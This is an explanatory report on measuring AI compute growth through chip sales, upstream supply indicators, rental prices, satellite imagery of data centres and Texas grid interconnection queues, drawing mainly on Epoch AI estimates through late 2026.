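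By October 2026 Epoch AI was reporting a lower growth rate. The computing power sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it had grown roughly sixfold, as companies rushed to buy the H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

The two headline rates measure different things, so they don't show a sudden drop during 2026. The January rate covers all capacity since 2022, including the surge of 2023, while the October rate covers only new sales since 2024. The total also responds slowly to a change in sales. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100e, three times the total a year before, so about 13 million were sold during 2025. If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times as high, they will add about 33 million and bring the total to 53 million. The total would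 then have grown 2.7-fold in 2026, down from threefold in 2025.

Sales growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. There may also have been a lull between product generations. Nvidia had started shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had not recorded any revenue from it by the end of July. A few more quarters of data should settle whether growth has slowed. For now, the doubling time has lengthened since 2023 and shows no sign of shortening, so the chip series gives no evidence of acceleration. Sales did accelerate in 2023, but in response to a new product, not to a faster-growing economy.

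The estimates come out fairly quickly. Epoch published its figures for third-quarter 2026 TPU shipments on 4 November, about five weeks after the quarter ended.

### More chips and better chips

Growth in H100e comes from both more chips and better performance per chip. For the largest AI clusters, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the number of chips and the performance per chip each grew 1.6-fold a year, which together give 2.6-fold annual growth. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI computing, and the largest clusters may not be typical, but its growth rate is close to the one Epoch finds for all sales since 2024.

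The proportions can be very different over a single quarter. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom's TPU shipments rose by about 65% to 800,000 chips, and their total computing power doubled to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. The average chip became about 21% more powerful because production moved to a newer model.

Epoch allows 1,453 watts for an H100 and 2,090 watts for a chip in a GB200 system, including each chip's share of the server and other computing equipment. The newer chip does 2.5 times the arithmetic for 1.4 times the power, so sales of newer chips can raise computing capacity faster than electricity use, even if every chip is running.

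Better chips also loosen the link between computing and money:

| Chip | H100e per chip | Estimated price | Price per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200, in 2025 | 1.00 | $25,600 | $25,600 |
| Nvidia GB200, per chip | 2.53 | $33,000–42,000 | $13,000–16,600 |
| Google TPU v7 | 2.3 | $12,000 | $5,200 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.66 | $4,000 | $6,100 |

The prices exclude most of the cost of servers, networks and buildings. For TPUs and Trainium, they are what Google and Amazon pay, which doesn't include a profit margin as large as Nvidia's of around 75%. If buyers moved from Nvidia's chips to custom ones, computing capacity could keep growing at the same rate while spending on chips slowed. An analyst who watched only revenue might mistake this slowdown for weakening demand.

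### Signs before the sale

An AI chip starts as a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. A factory then joins the die to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed it data quickly. This step is called advanced packaging. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, also dominates packaging with its CoWoS process. Both steps happen months before a chip designer records a sale.

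Packaging and memory, rather than logic dies, limited AI chip production in 2025, according to Epoch AI. They are therefore more useful indicators, because when packaging lines are full, chip output can grow only as fast as new lines open. The scarce input can change, so an indicator that worked in 2025 may not work in 2028. To track which input is scarce, Epoch AI estimates the share of the world's advanced packaging, memory and logic capacity that went into AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in each quarter of 2024 and 2025.

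In February 2025 Morgan Stanley used planned packaging allocations at TSMC to predict that about 1.1 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips would be made that year. Epoch at first thought this was too low, based on its evidence from data centres. Amazon later disclosed 1.4 million chips, which implies about 1.1 million for 2025 once Epoch subtracts roughly 300,000 for 2024. The packaging forecast was therefore earlier and more accurate than the estimate based on data centres. This is only one case, and the 2024 figure is uncertain, but it shows how far ahead upstream records can be used to forecast production.

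Orders for Google's TPUs gave a similar lead. SemiAnalysis says it saw large upward revisions to 2026 orders in the supply chain in early August 2025. Google and Anthropic confirmed in October that Anthropic would use up to a million TPUs, and quarterly shipments doubled in the third quarter of 2026. SemiAnalysis sells this kind of research and has an interest in recalling its successes, so the example is weak evidence about how often such signals are false.

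An H100 carries 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and a B200 carries 180, which is about 80 gigabytes per H100-equivalent (H100e) in both cases. Total HBM shipments should therefore move roughly in line with computing capacity, and somewhat before it. The relationship is loose, since the H200 has 141 gigabytes and the same arithmetic rate as the H100.

TSMC's monthly revenue is the upstream figure published soonest, but it includes chips for phones and ordinary computers, so a strong month may have nothing to do with AI. Nvidia's supply commitments, its promises to buy wafers, memory and packaging, are more specific to AI and show what the company expects to sell before it can sell it. But they can also rise because suppliers have raised prices or started demanding earlier promises, so analysts need to separate price from quantity, as they do with revenue.

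Companies' revenue forecasts, or guidance, cover only the next quarter. Broadcom's AI chip revenue more than tripled in a year to $16.7 billion in the quarter that ended in July 2026, according to TIKR's *Google, Anthropic and OpenAI just locked in Broadcom's Q3 earnings*. That is almost as much as its revenue from AI chips in the whole 2025 financial year. Broadcom forecast $21.7 billion for the following quarter, 30% more, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. Broadcom is growing much faster than the market, so part of its growth is a shift from one kind of chip to another.

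Plans that reach further ahead are less firm. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom has arranged with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to support more than 20 GW of computing for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. The first financing, of $35 billion, covers a 1 GW project for Anthropic, about a twentieth of the planned capacity.

### Rental prices and the balance of demand

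Sales records alone can't show whether slow growth comes from a shortage of chips or a shortage of customers, but rental prices can help. Cloud companies rent out chips by the hour, and the price of renting an H100 should normally fall as newer chips do the same work for less. AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, which would by itself lower the rental price of a fixed amount of computing by about 23% a year.

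The hourly price of a one-year H100 rental fell from about $3 in 2023 to just over $2 during 2024. Chip sales growth was slowing at the same time, so supply was evidently catching up with the rush of 2023. But Epoch reported in May 2026 that prices per chip-hour had risen by about 30% that year, and thought OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause. Rising rents on ageing chips suggest that supply now limits sales more than demand does, and that weak demand is unlikely to explain any slowdown.

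The rental market is a limited sample, however. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and they use much of it themselves or commit it under long contracts. A delay in connecting data centres to power would also raise rents, even if demand stayed the same.

### Who uses the chips

Most AI computing does not belong to the companies that develop the leading models, and much of it doesn't work for them either. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published in September, the estimates for December 2025 are:

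| Developer | Computing used, H100e | 90% interval | Share of 16 million running |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

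The last column uses Epoch's May estimate of how many chips were running, which assumes that chips take a quarter to install. Together the five developers had about 38% of that total. If installation takes two quarters, 12 million H100e were running and the five developers' share was about half. The world's other AI chips run smaller developers' models, recommend videos and advertisements, or serve other cloud customers.

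OpenAI's figure is the best supported, because the company disclosed that it used 1.9 GW of data centre capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch converts this to chips using the power needs of each chip model and Nvidia's sales mix. A separate estimate, based on the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing, gives 1.64 million H100e, within 6% of the power-based figure. The two methods agree less closely for the end of 2024, giving 384,000 H100e from power and 506,000 from spending. Anthropic's figure rests on weaker evidence, a leaked memo in which OpenAI estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW.

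OpenAI's computing grew about 17-fold in two years, faster than the world's stock. Epoch argues that OpenAI and Anthropic can keep outgrowing the industry for a while by taking a larger share of it. Suppose they have 20% of the world's AI computing and quadruple their use each year while the total triples. Their share then doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% within five. If the total grows only 2.5-fold a year, in line with the October estimate for sales, their share doubles in 18 months and reaches 80% in three years.

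The other users won't readily give up their chips, because advertising systems earn money too and Google needs computing for its own cloud customers. But some chips have already been reallocated. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100e, to Anthropic. The deal increased Anthropic's computing by about a quarter of its December total without anyone buying a chip. Growth in spending also fits Epoch's argument. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year by November 2026 and OpenAI's threefold.

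For a few years, the leading developers could expand much faster than chip sales, and AI's effect on the economy could speed up as a result. Once they hold most of the existing AI chips, they can keep quadrupling their computing power only if the industry's total quadruples too. Even with better chips, that would require investment to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch considers this feasible only if AI is already making the economy grow dramatically faster. A renewed acceleration of chip sales around the end of the decade would therefore be much stronger evidence of AI-driven growth than the 2023 surge was.

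### Corrections to the count

H100e measures only arithmetic, and many tasks depend at least as much on memory. To produce each new word, a language model has to read its stored parameters from memory, and the arithmetic units may have to wait for the data. The H200's memory moves 4.8 terabytes a second and the H100's moves 3.35, but both chips count as one H100e. Epoch considers its conversion most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the limit.

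In November 2026 Epoch introduced an Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and the links between chips. On this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. H100e may therefore greatly understate growth in the kind of computing that would do economic work. The index does not yet cover a long enough period to show whether agent capacity is accelerating.

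Chips also rarely run at their peak rate, but this distorts growth estimates only if the share of the peak they reach changes. If operators raised that share from 30% to 40%, the same chips would do a third more work. Comparing chip totals with electricity use can partly reveal such changes.

Some of the chips sold are not yet running. Nvidia may record revenue when it delivers to a server manufacturer, well before a data centre has the finished machines. The cloud company CoreWeave said installation took about three months in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year. If cumulative sales double every nine months, a delay of one quarter means that about a fifth of all chips sold are not yet running. Subtracting the latest quarter or two of sales corrects the estimate of how many are running. If the delay lengthened, for instance because buildings lacked power, sales would grow faster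 than usable computing.

Epoch doesn't subtract retired chips from its total. Chips probably last three to six years, so this matters little while sales grow quickly. At 2.5-fold annual growth, chips more than four years old make up under 3% of all chips ever sold, and chips more than three years old make up about 6%. Retirements matter more in a slowdown, when careful measurement is needed. If growth slowed to 30% a year and stayed there, chips more than four years old would eventually make up about 35% of the total, which would badly overstate the number of chips in use without a correction.

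Improvements in algorithms are the hardest to correct for. If computing needs halve every year, the rate Trammell and Korinek cite, 2.5-fold annual growth in hardware would become fivefold growth in effective computing, which would double about every five months instead of every nine. But that rate is an average over uneven progress. Epoch finds that the price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Some of that fall comes from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins, so multiplying it by the growth in chips would count some of the improvement twice.

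More efficient algorithms could raise or lower chip sales. A company that needs half as many chips for its current work may buy fewer, or it may find twice as much work worth doing at the lower price. Tracking the price of a fixed task alongside H100e helps distinguish efficiency gains from changes in chip sales. If AI first accelerated research into its own algorithms, that price could start falling faster while chip sales continued to double every nine months.

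## Measuring data centres from satellite images and permits

Chip sales give a good idea of how much AI computing exists, but not of where it is or whether it has power. Data centres are easier to locate because the largest campuses cover a thousand acres or more, their cooling equipment is usually outdoors, and most need public permits. Epoch AI combines satellite images with permits and company statements to estimate the size of individual sites and date each stage of their construction.

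### Finding and dating a site

The search usually starts with a news report, a company announcement or another database. After The New York Times reported on Amazon data centres in Mississippi, Epoch AI searched images of Madison County and found a large area of freshly cleared land. It recognised the buildings there because they matched an Amazon data centre it already knew in Indiana. A search for one site can also lead to others, as when Epoch AI came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for Meta's Prometheus site in an Ohio business park.

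From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse or a factory. Three features together distinguish it:

- Cooling units are rectangular boxes with fans on top, around the building or on its roof.
- Backup generators, usually diesel, are plain boxes in a row along the walls, sometimes with exhaust stacks.
- A substation, which connects the site to high-voltage power, looks in the United States like a grey slab with metal frames and cables. In China and the Gulf it may be inside a building.

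Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels ten metres wide, which is enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were built. Counting cooling fans requires pixels of 30 centimetres or less. A recent image at high resolution costs hundreds to several thousand dollars, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

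Permits can provide details that satellite images don't show. Data centres normally need an air-quality permit because their backup diesel generators pollute. The application gives the number of generators and the capacity of each, and often includes blueprints and the number of planned buildings. Generator capacity is a rough guide to a site's peak power, because the generators often have to carry the whole load if the grid fails. But the largest AI sites increasingly install much less backup than their full load would require, so generator capacity would understate their peak power.

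It is harder to tell when a finished building starts working, because the chips are indoors. In September 2025, neatly parked cars outside the first building at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, suggested that construction there was over, while trucks and building equipment still surrounded the second. Turning fans are another clue, and they leave coloured fringes in satellite images because the camera records each colour at a slightly different moment.

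### From fans to chips

Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment limits how much computing a building can hold. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to fit a statistical model. It predicts the capacity of a cooling unit from its type, the number and diameter of its fans and the floor space it takes up. The next steps are:

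IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead is slightly above one, because the equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lighting. IT power then gives the number of chips:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the processors, memory and networking inside each AI server. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers the other computing equipment in the building. If nobody has disclosed the chip model, Epoch AI infers it from the chips the owner was acquiring one quarter earlier.

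One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives them a combined cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document puts their water flow at 144,480 gallons a minute. By the industry's standard conversion, three gallons a minute correspond to 4,396 watts of cooling:

144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

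The two figures differ by less than 1%, which confirms the cooling capacity, but estimating IT power requires further assumptions. If the overhead factor is between 1 and 1.2 and Google installed no spare cooling towers, the building could support 175 to 210 MW of computing equipment.

Epoch AI could compare its model with a known cooling capacity in only two cases, and the model was almost exactly right in both. When checked against other kinds of reference, such as chip counts, its estimates were 77% to 118% of the reference value. But the model's early errors were larger, and Epoch AI tuned it partly on the same reference data, so these comparisons are not an independent test. Product specifications suggest that a cooling unit's true capacity could be half or double the prediction, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI's overall claim that 80% of its IT power estimates are within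 a factor of 1.4 of the truth seems more realistic. For a site estimated at 500 MW, that implies an 80% chance that the true figure is between 357 and 700 MW.

The model also depends on identifying the cooling equipment correctly. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first applied its model for evaporative cooling towers to what were actually air-cooled condensers and got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. A mistake that overstated a site's power capacity by 50% would be much easier to miss.

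There is more evidence about Abilene than about most sites. It is the first site of Stargate, a data centre programme run by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, and has eight buildings. Epoch AI gathered six estimates of facility power per building, some from direct reports and others from the cooling and chip models. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI judged 147 MW the most trustworthy.

The chip count supports this choice. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), the builder, Crusoe, disclosed 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips per building. At 2,090 watts each, they would need 104.5 MW. Crusoe separately reported 103 MW of IT power per building, which implies a peak PUE of 1.43 if facility power is 147 MW. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* adds that in September 2026 an Oracle executive described six delivered buildings as 618 MW, which is also 103 MW each. Abilene's figures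 are unusually solid mainly because the companies disclosed so much, so they provide less support for estimates at sites where fans are the only evidence.

### Checking what companies announce

The Federation of American Scientists uses images mainly to test public claims. Its analyst also worked on Epoch AI's database, so the two projects are not fully independent.

In October 2024 the developer Khazna announced that it had broken ground on a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. A satellite image from the day before shows disturbed ground inside a new perimeter, so the claim was accurate. In April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete. Images from that month show unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August, though Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna had first promised operation by the third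 quarter of 2025, but in its April statement it moved completion of the initial phase to December 2026.

Permits can be just as misleading. At xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis, photographs taken from an aeroplane in April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines, although the company had permits for only 15. Images also helped to estimate the site's grid power. One substation was about the same size as another that the local utility had labelled as 150 MW, which suggested a similar capacity. The utility later announced 150 MW.

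Researchers disagree about how much more the images can reveal. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that they are of limited use for tracking computing, because it is hard to tell from them how many chips a data centre has, what type they are and how much power they use. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that ordinary satellite images don't show the chips, but considers broad estimates of capacity worthwhile. Epoch AI's results since then support the Federation's view for power, but Heim and Pilz's objection still largely holds for chips, because Epoch AI usually has to infer the chip model from sales.

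Epoch AI's November 2026 study, *Huawei Horinger*, estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the computing capacity of xAI's Colossus 2, which Epoch AI described as the world's largest AI data centre. Part of the difference is in IT power, which is 170 MW at Horinger, or 18% of Colossus 2's. The rest comes from the chips. Epoch AI assumes that Horinger uses Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C, and estimates that they provide the equivalent of about 480 Nvidia H100s per megawatt, against about 1,180 at Colossus 2. The satellite images are therefore good evidence that Horinger is a much smaller site, but the 7% figure also depends on Epoch AI having identified the chips correctly.

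### Records at a single site

The doubling times of the single-site records, ten months for IT power and seven for computing, together imply how fast computing per watt is improving:

Computing: 2^(12/7) ≈ 3.28-fold a year

Power: 2^(12/10) ≈ 2.30-fold a year

Computing per watt: 3.28 ÷ 2.30 ≈ 1.43-fold a year

This fits Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, which reports that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year. The agreement is a weak check, because Epoch AI calculates most sites' computing from their power and the efficiency of the chips their owners probably use. Dividing computing by power therefore mostly gives back the efficiency Epoch AI assumed.

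The site with the most power can also differ from the site with the most computing. In Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, came first in November 2026 with 1,037 MW of IT power, ahead of Colossus 2 with 946 MW. But Colossus 2 had more computing, 1.11 million H100e against 818,000, because its chips do more arithmetic per watt.

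The seven-month doubling time comes from only ten observations. Epoch AI tested it by randomly varying the sizes and dates within their likely errors and refitting the trend, 1,000 times. For record-holding sites, it allowed for errors of around a factor of 1.3 in computing power and three months in the date. Most of the resulting growth rates were between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year, or doubling times of five to ten months. If the true doubling time shortened from seven months to six, it would take years to detect the change in this series.

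Estimates of past capacity can also change. In June 2026 Epoch AI listed Meta's Prometheus as the largest site, with 760,000 H100e. By late November Prometheus was not in the top five, even though the fifth-largest site had only 637,000 H100e. Meta is unlikely to have removed enough chips to explain this, so Epoch AI had probably lowered its estimate or redrawn the site's boundaries.

In its June analysis, Epoch AI expected no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It then expected two sites to bring the record back to its trend: QTS's Cedar Rapids site in Iowa, with 3.5 million H100e in November 2027, and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, with 3.7 million in January 2028. Extending the seven-month doubling to January 2028 gives about 5 million H100e, so Hyperion would be somewhat below that trend. Epoch AI concluded that the record was unlikely to grow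 faster than its current trend through 2028.

This is useful evidence against an imminent acceleration, at least in the size of the largest sites. It is stronger for 2027 than for the end of 2028, because Epoch AI includes a planned site only once construction has started. If a company can build a gigawatt of capacity in 12 months, as xAI has tried to do, a site not yet under construction in early 2027 could become the largest yet in 2028.

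### More sites in the database

The total capacity of all the sites in the database has grown partly because Epoch AI keeps finding more of them:

| Date | Sites | Estimated share of world AI computing |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 13 | 15% |
| March 2026 | Not given | 26% |
| September 2026 | 86 | 44% |
| 3 December 2026 | 96, as of late November | 46% (90% interval 30–79%) |

The 96 sites had 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of facility power. But coverage had roughly tripled in 13 months, so the total would have roughly tripled even if the world's computing had not grown. Measuring growth fairly requires following the same sites over time. Epoch AI can do this even for newly found sites by reconstructing their history from archived satellite images.

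The coverage figure isn't an independent check on chip sales, because Epoch AI calculates it by dividing the computing power at known sites by its own estimate of chips sold. The data on chips and data centres also partly overlap. Epoch AI estimates xAI's chips from xAI's data centres and uses Amazon's data centres to help estimate Amazon's chips, though it excludes such figures when it uses chip data to estimate data centres.

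### How much warning cleared land gives

At Abilene, land clearing began around 31 May 2024, almost eight months before OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate at the White House. Cleanview, a firm that tracks data centre and power projects, also dates the clearing to about then. The first building was running by late September 2025, 16 months after clearing began, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two of the eight buildings started running in November 2026, after 29 months. At Horinger, the first building took 20 months.

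The age of the available images shortens this warning. When Epoch AI updated its pages on the two sites in early November 2026, the latest images were from late July and late August. Even after a delay of three months, cleared land would give more than a year's notice of the first building. Cleared land is a poor guide to how large the site will be, so that information has to come from permits or company plans. Roofs are a more definite sign but appear later. Abilene's fourth building had a complete roof by September 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that it began operating eight months later.

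The forecast dates tend to be too early. In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast when five sites would reach 1 GW of facility power. Multiplying its later IT power figures by a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, or 1.43 at Abilene, gives estimates of facility power that roughly check those forecasts. The New Carlisle date comes from a separate satellite analysis in Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*.

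| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | January 2026 | Passed 1 GW in March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 (xAI) | February 2026 | About half of its November computing in early April |
| Fayetteville, Georgia (Microsoft) | March 2026, borderline | About 760–890 MW in November |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | Below about 660 MW in November |
| Abilene (Oracle) | July 2026 | About 880 MW in September; 1.2 GW estimated for November |

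All five sites missed their dates, New Carlisle by about two months and Abilene by about four. At Fayetteville and Prometheus, Epoch AI may simply have overestimated the size of the buildings. Cedar Rapids also missed its date in 2026. In June, Epoch AI expected it to have 990,000 H100e by mid-November, but it was not among the five largest sites later in November.

If capacity doubles every ten months and every site opens four months late, capacity on any given date will be 24% below forecast, but its growth rate will be the same. A forecast based on construction sites should therefore be more reliable for the trend than for the level.

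A building that looks finished in satellite images may not be operating. On 17 April 2026 Epoch AI counted four Abilene buildings as operational, partly because they looked complete from above. Five days later Oracle said that 200 MW was running, which is only two buildings' worth. Epoch AI then moved the operational date for the third and fourth buildings to late May. In June Cleanview reported, citing Crusoe, that they still weren't online, although the building permits had given March as the completion date. Cleanview also cites reporting by The Information that problems with power and cooling equipment took the site offline for days at a time during its first winter.

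Companies sometimes pause or drop projects. Microsoft paused the second phase of Fairwater in Wisconsin in January 2025. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected the whole site to be running by September 2027, but a year later it expected completion in the second quarter of 2028. OpenAI dropped a planned expansion at Abilene from 1.2 to 2.1 GW, but Microsoft then took over the adjacent 900 MW site. Satellite images would have shown construction continuing, even though someone tracking only OpenAI's plans would have recorded a cancellation.

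These cases are too few to establish how often construction stops. Still, a company that has cleared land and poured foundations has committed far more than one that has only announced a project. SynMax estimated that only about a third of the projects claiming a 2026 opening would open that year. That estimate is therefore probably too pessimistic for sites already under construction.

### Sites and users that images miss

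Small data centres are the largest known gap. Epoch AI generally includes a site only if it will eventually have about 100 MW or more of IT power, though the threshold is lower outside the United States. Together, smaller sites could provide substantial computing power, especially for running models, which doesn't require one enormous campus. If companies shifted from large sites to many small ones, the capacity of the largest site could level off while total capacity kept growing.

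Coverage is also weaker abroad, where permits may not be online. In China, Epoch AI has to rely more on images, local government notices and reports about chip supplies. Cloud hides some regions for long periods, and some buildings have no obvious outdoor cooling. Amazon's standard design can house tens of thousands of its Trainium chips without a visible fan, although Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

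Thermal satellite images might help to distinguish a busy data centre from one that is finished but idle, by showing heat from the roof and cooling equipment. The Federation of American Scientists presents this as a subject for future research and points to HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 that can measure heat at a resolution of up to 3.5 metres.

Satellite images don't show who is using a data centre's computers. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a Chinese site with 221 MW of IT power, but identifies ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, only as a possible owner and user of the chips. In the United States, AI developers rent computing from cloud companies under contracts that are often secret. When xAI rented its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis to Anthropic, the change was not visible from above.

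## Grid connection requests, network upgrades and equipment orders

Satellite images show a project only once work on the ground has started. Developers have usually requested grid power before then, and the grid operator records these requests in an interconnection queue. These queues greatly overstate how much developers will build. The best-documented example is in Texas, where the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid for most of the state.

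### From request to live power

A developer in Texas first sends a request to the company that owns the local power lines, giving the project's location, the amount of power it needs and the date it hopes to connect. According to Texas Public Radio's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy, grid regulators are close* (2026), a company used to be able to get in line just by filling out an information form.

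Engineers then study whether the lines can carry the extra power and what upgrades they would need. ERCOT used to study projects one at a time, in a system designed for 40 to 50 of them, but it received 225 new requests in 2025. ERCOT's chief executive, Vegas (2026), explains in *ERCOT Update* that the system broke down because approval did not reserve capacity. A new project in the same area therefore invalidated earlier studies, and ERCOT had to repeat them for every affected project that was not yet running. In KEDT's *ERCOT to update planning process for connecting data centers, other large loads* (2026), Jeff Billo, a senior ERCOT official, calls this a "study doom loop".

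In June 2026 the state's utility regulator approved a replacement process for connecting large electricity users. ERCOT will now study qualifying projects of 75 MW or more together and divide the available capacity among them. The first group, Batch Zero, will receive yearly allocations for 2028 to 2032. According to Texas Energy Report's *PUC Approves ERCOT's Batch Zero Process for Connecting Large Electricity Users* (2026), the resulting transmission plan is expected in autumn 2027 and applications to the next batch in summer 2027.

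The developer also has to sign an agreement, prove that it controls the site and post a financial security, which for Batch Zero is $50,000 per megawatt. It pays towards the new lines and substations that the utility builds. Shortly before the site connects, ERCOT checks that the grid will remain stable. ERCOT gives approval to energise only after that, and the site may take several more years to reach its full demand.

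| Stage | What it reveals | Notice before power |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Location, size and hoped-for date | Often years |
| Study | Whether the grid can supply the site, and what upgrades it needs | From under a year to about five years in Batch Zero |
| Agreement and deposit | Money committed and control of the land | Depends on the upgrades |
| Orders for the slowest equipment | A developer preparing to build | 18 months or more |
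| Stability check | A site close to completion | 5–8 months |
| Approval to energise | A site that may start drawing power | Little or none |

The stability check covers far fewer projects than the queue but is much better evidence. ERCOT has required it for all large consumers only since February 2026 (Billo, 2026, *Interconnection and Grid Analysis Update*), so there is no long series yet.

### Ten times as many requests in two years

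By June 2026, ERCOT was tracking about 474 GW of connection requests from large consumers, roughly 90% of which came from data centres (Vegas, 2026, in a second *ERCOT Update*). For comparison, demand on the whole Texas grid peaked at 91 GW that July (ERCOT, 2026).

Two years earlier, the queue was 47.9 GW, according to ERCOT's *LLI Queue Status Update* (2024). It had since grown about tenfold, doubling roughly every seven months. This would be very strong evidence of a build-out if requests reliably predicted construction.

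Electricity use by the same class of customers has grown much more slowly than the queue. ERCOT (2026) reports that by June it had approved 8,926 MW to energise but observed only 3,966 MW in use, based on the sum of each site's highest demand during the month. In March, ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) put approvals at 9,042 MW and observed use at 3,883 MW. Between the two reports, the queue grew from about 410 GW to 474 GW, or 16%, while observed use rose by 2%.

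Some of the gap between approved and observed power is normal, because a site doesn't install all its equipment on the first day, but published figures for "connected" load need to be read with care. In August 2025 a lawyer quoted by S&P Global said that 7 GW of large consumers were connected. He was probably counting approvals, since ERCOT was observing much less than that in use almost a year later.

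In September 2026 ERCOT sorted the requests for Batch Zero. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* gives the results:

| Classification | Projects | Requested power |
|---|---|---|
| Base load | 204 | 66.4 GW |
| Studied load | 158 | 127.9 GW |
| Excluded from Batch Zero | 373 | 302.2 GW |

Base load consists of sites that are already running or far enough along for ERCOT to take them as given in the study. Studied load competes for the remaining capacity. The three classes add up to 496.5 GW, slightly more than the June total, so the two counts evidently don't cover exactly the same requests.

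ERCOT excluded 302 GW of projects mainly because they lacked required studies, not because it had found them to be fake. In its preliminary count in July, 274 GW lacked a qualifying study and another 20 GW lacked a computer model of how the site would behave on the grid. Some serious developers may have applied too late for an overloaded system to process their requests. A project without a study is still years behind one with a building contract, so the two shouldn't count equally in a forecast.

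### Why developers ask for more than they need

Suppose a company wants one 1 GW data centre and thinks any given site has a 40% chance of getting power on time. If it applies for one site, it has a 40% chance of success. If it applies for five, and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.6^5 ≈ 92%

The company has acted sensibly, but the queue now contains 5 GW of requests for 1 GW of demand. BIC Magazine's *Texas grid sees 233 GW in data center requests* describes companies applying at several sites and then going ahead with whichever turns out best. Other applicants are speculators who hope to profit from a place in the queue but lack the money and customers to build.

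Long waits can therefore make queues grow further, because an early place becomes more valuable and everyone has a reason to apply sooner and in more places. A coming rule change can have the same effect. In March 2026 ERCOT reported 137 new submissions, totalling about 140 GW by 2036, while it was preparing to close the old process. Some developers may have been trying to apply before the rules changed, though demand for AI computing was also growing quickly.

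Nobody has a long record of how many large consumers eventually connect. Dividing the 3,966 MW in use in June 2026 by the 47,879 MW in the queue two years earlier gives a crude estimate of 8%. Using approved power instead gives 19%. Both figures include sites that were already running in 2024, so they are too high as measures of new construction. But many of the 2024 projects were not due to open by 2026, so more of them may still connect.

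Connection requests from power plants have a much longer history. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up*, a survey of US generator queues, found in its 2024 edition that only about 14% of the capacity that applied between 2000 and 2018 was operating by the end of 2023. Around 2,600 GW of generators and storage was then waiting, roughly twice the capacity of all existing US power plants. Data centre developers may complete a larger share of their projects because some have very rich customers, but they can also move a project to another state more easily than wind farm developers, who need windy sites.

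### What a deposit filters out

Texas's Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, requires large customers to pay a $100,000 fee and disclose duplicate connection requests. The disclosure is probably more useful than the fee, which is only $100 per megawatt on a 1 GW project. The $50,000 per megawatt security comes to $50 million on the same project.

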